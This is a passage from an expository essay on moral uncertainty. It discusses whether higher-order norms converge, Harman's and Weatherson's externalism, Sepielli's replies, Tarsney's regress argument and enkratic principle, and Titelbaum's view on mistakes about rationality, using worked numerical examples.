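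Suppose an act is worth 10 according to one moral theory and 0 according to another. The agent is unsure which of two rules to use to combine these values. One rule weights the higher value by 0.6 and the lower by 0.4, and the other weights them by 0.3 and 0.7. She has the same doubt at every order.

| Order | Value with weight 0.6 | Value with weight 0.3 | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second | 6 | 3 | 3 |
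| Third | 4.8 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Fourth | 4.44 | 4.17 | 0.27 |

Each step reduces the gap to 30% of its previous size, and both values approach 30/7, or about 4.29. If the alternative is certain to be worth 4, the rules rank the acts differently at the second and third orders but the same way from the fourth order on. If the alternative is worth exactly 30/7, the rankings differ at every finite order, because one value is always above 30/7 and the other below. The agent could still calculate the limit and find that the acts are tied.

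Compromise narrows the gap but does not guarantee that it closes. If the rules allowed less compromise at each higher order, an initial gap of 10 could fall to 7.5, then 6.67, then 6.25, and never go below 5. One version of the theorem excludes this by assuming that the agent has the same credences in the same rules at every order, and that small changes in the values these rules combine make only small changes in the result.

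The other version continues the series beyond all the finite orders, into transfinite ones. If a gap remains after infinitely many steps, the agent can consider rules for that situation too, and compromising rules will narrow the gap again. Tarsney notes that his conditions guarantee convergence only at transfinite orders, and that convergence at finite orders requires further substantial assumptions. Nobody can deliberate through infinitely many orders one at a time, so a real agent would need a shortcut.

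Tarsney's main objection is that several widely discussed norms do not meet the conditions. The favourite-theory rule is not compromising. If the likelier theory gives an act 10 and the other gives it 0, the rule gives it 10. This rule is one of the two the diner takes seriously, so the theorem does not guarantee that her doubts will converge. Another proposal, My Favorite Option, is to choose the act most likely to be permissible, and it does not seem to involve a cardinal scale of value. Many moral theories are also incomplete or non-cardinal.

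He adds that an ideal reasoner should plausibly have some credence in infinitely many norms, with no limit to the values they give an act. Convergence can then fail even if every norm is complete, cardinal and compromising, because there may be no highest value for compromise to lower.

Even when values do converge, the result can be hard to accept. Suppose an act has a 99% chance of being worth 100 and a 1% chance of being worth 0. At every order the agent is 99% confident in maximising expected value and 1% confident in a pessimistic rule that gives each act its lowest possible value. The act's expected value is 99 at the second order and 98.01 at the third, and keeps falling by 1% at each step. Its value on the pessimistic rule is always 0, so both values approach 0, even though the pessimistic rule is not compromising. The agent should then prefer an alternative that is certain to be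 worth 1, despite being almost sure that the pessimistic rule is wrong. Trammell also finds this kind of result deeply counterintuitive. If the agent gives some credence to an equally extreme optimistic rule as well, the possible values will range from 0 to 100 at every order, and she will have no fixed point.

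## The case for a norm that binds whatever the agent believes

If going up through the orders may never give the diner a verdict, perhaps some norm applies to her whether or not she believes it. Externalists about norms hold that at least one norm applies in this way. Internalists hold that a norm applies only to people who believe it, or who at least believe its verdict in the case at hand.

Some externalists hold that the true moral theory binds agents whatever they believe, and conclude that moral uncertainty makes no difference to what anyone ought to do. Tarsney holds that a rule for acting under moral uncertainty binds agents in this way.

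### Harman's father and daughter

Harman defends the more radical view in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, the paper that contains the case of Mary. Her main example is Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He then hears speeches by a conservative who thinks teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. The speaker doesn't dispute any of Bob's beliefs about ordinary facts, such as how well women drive. Bob remains 90% sure that he ought to teach Sue, but he now has 10% credence in the conservative view.

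Suppose that refusing is wrong by 1 unit on Bob's old view and that teaching her is wrong by 20 units on the conservative one. Hedging then favours refusing by

0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 units.

Harman thinks this verdict is plainly false. Bob knows he would be treating Sue worse than her brother because she is female, and she could reasonably resent it even if she knew he was only being careful. On Harman's own view, which she calls actualism, what a person subjectively ought to do usually depends on her beliefs about ordinary facts and on which moral theory is actually true. Moral credences matter only as evidence about ordinary facts. For example, if a trusted adviser warns that pressing an unlabelled button might be gravely wrong, that is a reason to think pressing it might kill someone.

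Some cases seem to support hedging. Bernard, a slaveholder in the early 1800s, is 90% sure that he ought to beat his slaves when they disobey and 10% sure that doing so is deeply wrong. He obviously should not beat them. Harman agrees, but her explanation doesn't rely on his 10% doubt. She argues that he should not beat them because he knows he would be beating captive people, which is in fact wrong.

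Harman also argues from blame. In her view, people deserve blame for an act only if they subjectively ought not to have done it. If moral convictions settled what people subjectively ought to do, a sincere conviction would excuse almost anything. Max, who works for a Mafia family, is certain that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect the family's money. Harman thinks he is clearly to blame, because he knows he is killing innocent people. By contrast, a woman who poisons her husband with what she believes is medicine doesn't know she is harming him.

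An uncertaintist might answer that there are several subjective oughts and that Harman is discussing a different one. Harman replies that if the uncertaintist's ought depends on Bob's whole state of mind, then it is false that he ought to refuse, just as it is false that Mary ought to believe her conclusion. If it depends only on his moral beliefs, the claim may be true but is uninteresting. She compares it to the claim that Nora ought, going by Tom's word alone, to agree with him that the earth is not more than 6,000 years old, when she also knows that scientists agree it is. Harman thinks an ought of this kind is useless.

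### Sepielli's replies

Sepielli answers the case of Bob by appealing to epistemic probabilities, which can differ from Bob's credences. Sepielli puts the probability of the conservative view at about zero, because he thinks morality concerns things like pleasure, pain and autonomy, not anyone's "proper role". At that probability, hedging favours teaching Sue. He also suggests that a moral belief may excuse someone only to the extent that it matches the epistemic probabilities. This suggestion would need refining, since accepting a complicated theory with a hidden inconsistency is a failure of cleverness rather than a failure of character like Bob's.

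This gives the right verdict on Bob but doesn't help him. If he thought aloud, he would express his credence by saying there is a 10% chance the conservative is right. He would then refuse, doing his best to follow Sepielli's norm. Other people can say that he has misjudged the probabilities, but he has no way of noticing this himself. Uncertaintists make much the same complaint about actualism.

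Brian Weatherson gives a general form of this criticism in his 2019 book *Normative Externalism*. He argues that internalists become radical subjectivists if they say a person should follow the principles she thinks her evidence supports, and adopt a kind of externalism if they say she should follow the principles her evidence really supports. Sepielli's use of epistemic probabilities puts him much closer to the second position. Harman would not accept the change either, since she also rejects versions of uncertaintism that count only justified moral beliefs. She would still blame Max even if he had learned his morality from people he had good reason to trust.

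Sepielli's defence therefore depends on showing that his ought is interesting. He accepts that it leaves out some of what the agent believes and that many oughts of this kind are useless. Suppose a friend dares Nora to get a tattoo of the monster Cthulhu. Relative only to the reasons in favour, she ought to get it, but she has no use for advice that ignores the reasons against. But someone in moral doubt can use an ought based on the probabilities of moral theories to find her best try, and actualism cannot help her with that. Sepielli expects that even his critics, when seriously unsure about a moral question, weigh the chances that each view is right and try to weigh them well.

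He also thinks Harman's position is unstable. If Bob's moral beliefs have no bearing on what he ought to do given everything he believes, it is odd for them to determine what he ought to do relative to those moral beliefs alone. That would be like calling an act illegal relative to a stranger's comment on the internet. This argument is weaker, because Harman grants only that people can talk this way and attaches no importance to it.

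### Hedden and Weatherson

Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), challenges the claim that anyone needs such an ought. He considers why philosophers wanted a subjective ought in the first place. Someone who gives a friend rat poison, reasonably taking it for painkillers, may have had no way of knowing the truth. She needed guidance that she could use, and her ignorance excuses her. Hedden tentatively argues that these considerations do not extend to moral ignorance:

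- Fundamental moral truths may be a priori, meaning that people could in principle discover them by reasoning alone.
- An excuse doesn't require a special ought. A brutal upbringing can partly excuse a violent act without there being any sense in which the person ought to have done it.
- A good person cares about honesty or the welfare of her friends. Wanting a rule that minimises her expected wrongdoing is, he thinks, a kind of moral fetishism.

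The point about excuses is sound, but Sepielli can accept it because his case rests on guidance. The other two points are less convincing. Mathematical truths are a priori too, but an engineer who needs an unproved theorem must still decide how far to rely on it. As for fetishism, the diner may hedge simply because she cares about the pig and is unsure how much its suffering counts.

Hedden also uses an example to argue that units of value cannot be compared across theories. He imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness from x to x/2. Total happiness would rise by 6 billion x, and average happiness would fall by x/2. If we use these figures as they stand, someone unsure whether total or average happiness matters should support the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999% sure that the average matters. We could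 multiply the average by some large number, but Hedden sees nothing in either theory that determines which number to use. This is a serious problem for hedging at any order, but it doesn't show that there is no second-order ought, because the favourite-theory rule needs no such comparison.

Weatherson's case against internalism does not depend on the details of hedging. Field (2020), in *Normative Externalism by Brian Weatherson*, quotes his view that people should conform to their principles if those principles are good, but should do so "because they are good, not because they are one's own". Weatherson adds, in a passage that Tarsney quotes, that anyone who proposes a theory imposes a standard that some people will sincerely reject. This is as true of Sepielli's second-order theory as of Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. Weatherson compares someone looking for a thoroughly subjective standard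 to Ponce de León, the explorer who, according to legend, searched for the fountain of youth.

Sepielli can accept this point. On his view, the diner ought, in the second-order sense, to abstain even if she is certain that hedging is a mistake, and in that sense he is an externalist about every order. He differs from Weatherson in denying that any one of these norms overrides the others.

### Tarsney's regress argument

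Tarsney turns the guidance regress into an argument for externalism. It concerns the instant reasoner mentioned earlier, whom he calls an unbounded agent and who can still be unsure which moral theory is true. In plain words, his premises are:

1. **P1.** An agent may rationally choose an act only if some true norm permits it and her beliefs make that norm apply to her.
2. **P2.** Suppose internalism is true and an unbounded agent has some credence in a rival norm of the same order that forbids the act. Then the norm permitting it does not apply to her unless a true higher-order norm permits the act in light of her doubt, and that norm applies to her too.
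3. **P3.** For any act, rationality requires her to have some credence, at every order, in a norm that forbids it.
4. **P4.** It is at least sometimes possible for an unbounded agent to choose in a fully rational way.

By P3, she has doubts at every order. By P2, any norm that permits the act applies to her only if a higher one does, and the same is true of the higher one. No norm permitting the act applies to her, so by P1 she may not choose it. Since this holds for every act, she can never choose rationally, which contradicts P4. Tarsney concludes that internalism is false.

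Tarsney uses an unbounded agent so that nobody can reject the argument on the grounds that thinking takes time. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, discusses a separate regress that arises because thinking takes time and effort. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement may first have to decide how to make that decision, and then how to decide that. Tarsney's agent doesn't face this regress. He thinks his conclusion also holds for ordinary people, because internalism demands more deliberation than externalism does, and it would be strange if those demands applied only to the agents less able to meet them.

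P1 is close to trivial, and few people will want to deny P4. Tarsney therefore expects internalists to attack P2, perhaps by appealing to doubts that never come to mind, or P3, by appealing to convergence. P3 may look too strong because it requires doubt, so he offers a weaker version on which such doubt is permissible for most agents. P4 would then have to be the claim that rational doubt should not leave an agent with nothing she may do, which is also plausible.

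His second argument does not depend on a regress. Suppose a norm can require an act only if the agent's credence that the act is required is at least 0.5. Someone who knew this, and who was 47% sure that she was required to abstain, could conclude with certainty that she was not required to, which is suspicious reasoning. Also, if believing an act permissible were enough to make it permissible, it would be hard to see what the belief was about.

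### The enkratic principle

Tarsney thinks only one norm needs to bind agents whatever they believe, and he proposes the enkratic principle. The simplest version rationally requires an agent to do whatever she is certain she objectively ought to do. To cover uncertainty, he generalises this to a requirement to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an act's choiceworthiness is the strength of the objective reasons for it. He treats this version as an example and would allow others, such as one that permits more caution about risk.

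The diner ought to hedge by abstaining, whatever she thinks of hedging as a rule. Abstaining is better by 3.95 units. What she ought to do depends on her credences in the two moral theories but not on her confidence in the favourite-theory rule, so moral uncertainty remains relevant and the regress stops at the second order.

Tarsney's account of practical rationality makes it less arbitrary to stop there. On his account, being practically rational means responding appropriately to one's beliefs about objective reasons. If the pig's suffering matters, it is a reason against eating the meat, whereas the correctness of the favourite-theory rule is not in itself a reason for or against eating anything.

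The two kinds of belief are not completely separate, though. Tarsney leaves open that people have objective reason to be rational. Suppose the diner thinks that this reason is worth 5 units, and that eating is 90% likely to be the rational choice and abstaining 10% likely. The case for eating then gains

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 units,

which just outweighs the 3.95 against it. This does not restart the regress, because the enkratic principle still delivers the verdict. But her doubts about rationality have changed what she ought to do, by way of her beliefs about reasons. Tarsney's claim is only that they have no direct effect.

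Hedden's problem about comparisons also arises here. Tarsney suggests treating all moral theories as assigning values on one shared scale. Someone who cannot say how the average view compares with the total view is then unsure which of several versions of these views is right, where the versions differ in how much is at stake. She can do the calculation by dividing her credence among these versions, though she still has to decide how much to give each one.

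A deeper worry is that, if Sepielli is right that nobody can be guided by a norm she doubts, the diner cannot use the enkratic principle even though it applies to her. In that case, Tarsney has shown at most that she would be rational to abstain. He could reply that she doesn't need to think about the principle, since she might simply notice that she risks serious cruelty for a small gain and leave the meat. Many people plausibly deal with moral doubt this way, but the reply does not help someone who already wonders whether such risks should affect her choice.

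### Why not stop at the first order?

Harman and Weatherson can also end the regress, one order earlier. Tarsney's main argument against them uses a case from a 2020 paper by Abelard Podgorski. Robinson examines the case in detail in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* (2022). An angel who is honest and knows what is good gives Heloise, an ethics professor, a box and tells her that opening it will make something good happen. Heloise can tell from a squeal inside that the box contains either an azzip or a buzzip, both imaginary creatures. She divides her credence equally between two theories about the value of releasing them.

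| Creature released | Value on theory A | Value on theory B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Azzip | +1 | −2 |
| Buzzip | −2 | +1 |

Because the angel is honest, either theory A is true and the box holds an azzip, or theory B is true and it holds a buzzip. Either way, opening the box is worth 1 and leaving it shut is worth 0. If theory A is true and we ignore Heloise's moral credences, as the first-order externalist does, then opening the box has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, because she thinks the two creatures equally likely. On this view, she ought to leave the box shut, even though she is certain, and correct, that opening it would be better. The enkratic principle avoids this result.

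Tarsney considers the objection nearly decisive. Robinson replies that the calculation omits a relevant fact: an honest angel has told Heloise the gift is good. Once we include it, opening the box is worth 1, whatever her credences in the two theories. One can object that the angel's statement is itself about what is good. Robinson concludes that externalists can meet this and stronger versions of the argument, but only by adopting a specific account of what makes uncertainty relevant and giving up the usual definitions of moral and factual uncertainty. So the case is not decisive, but it challenges the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty, which first-order externalists need more than anyone.

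### Two ways to read the hierarchy

Tarsney's two readings of Sepielli's *Noûs* article lead to different answers to the regress argument. If there is no single notion of rationality, P1 and P4 have no definite meaning until we say which order they concern. The diner is then permitted to eat in the third-order sense but not in the second-order sense, so no contradiction arises.

On this reading, Sepielli cannot say whether a person in doubt at every order can act rationally, only which orders a given act satisfies. The reading also makes it harder to defend his answer to the guidance regress, which is that a leap at a higher order is better than a leap at a lower one. If the orders share no scale, it is unclear what makes the higher leap better. He could say that it is better by the agent's own standards, but those standards have already failed to settle what she should do.

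On the other reading, Sepielli accepts a single standard, which Tarsney connects with the article's notion of "global systemic rationality", and rejects P4. Even an unbounded agent may then be unable to choose fully rationally. One could develop this by saying that an act is fully rational only if it is right at every order. The diner would then fail whatever she does, since eating is second-order wrong and abstaining is third-order wrong.

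That is a harsh verdict on doubts that may be reasonable. If the first order counts, a person with excellent but misleading grounds for a false moral theory could also fail to be fully rational merely by acting on it. Sepielli could exclude the first order, but he would have to explain why. He would also have to rank the orders against each other to say which of the diner's failures is worse. The reading on which there is no single standard therefore raises fewer problems for him.

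### Whether the diner's doubt is itself a mistake

Someone might say that the diner's real failing is her confidence in a false rule. In *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015), Titelbaum argues that it is irrational to be mistaken about what rationality requires. Most false beliefs can be rational if the evidence is misleading, but Titelbaum holds that a person's total evidence can never make it rational for her to have false beliefs about what rationality requires. He limits the thesis to truths that one can know a priori, so you need not be irrational if you are misled about which requirement a friend wrote on a napkin.

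He bases the thesis on what he calls the Akratic Principle, which says that it is always a rational flaw to have an attitude, such as an intention, while believing that rationality forbids it. Roughly, suppose rationality required an intention but, because of misleading evidence, also required the belief that the intention was forbidden. A person could then meet both requirements only by having the intention and the belief together, which the principle rules out.

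In Weatherson's counterexample, brilliant Kantian teachers have convinced Frances that lying is wrong, and a man with an axe comes to her door looking for her flatmate. Weatherson thinks she should lie but should also believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum replies that any reason to believe her teachers is equally a reason to do what they recommend. If rationality requires her to lie, then whatever makes this so is also a reason to doubt her teachers.

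If hedging is correct and people can know this a priori, Titelbaum's thesis implies that the diner is irrational to believe in the favourite-theory rule. Sepielli could agree and still say that eating is third-order right as long as she believes the rule, because Titelbaum is assessing her attitudes as a whole, not advising her what to do about them. His thesis also doesn't end the regress, because it rules out false beliefs about rationality but not uncertainty about it. Tarsney points out that rejecting P3 in this way would take the much stronger claim that rationality requires certainty about every such truth.

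The three philosophers would judge the diner differently if she abstained while believing that abstaining was irrational. Tarsney would call her choice rational because it fits her beliefs about the pig and the farm workers. Titelbaum would find a flaw in her overall state, which she could remove by giving up the false belief. Sepielli would say she did what she second-order ought to do but third-order ought not to do.
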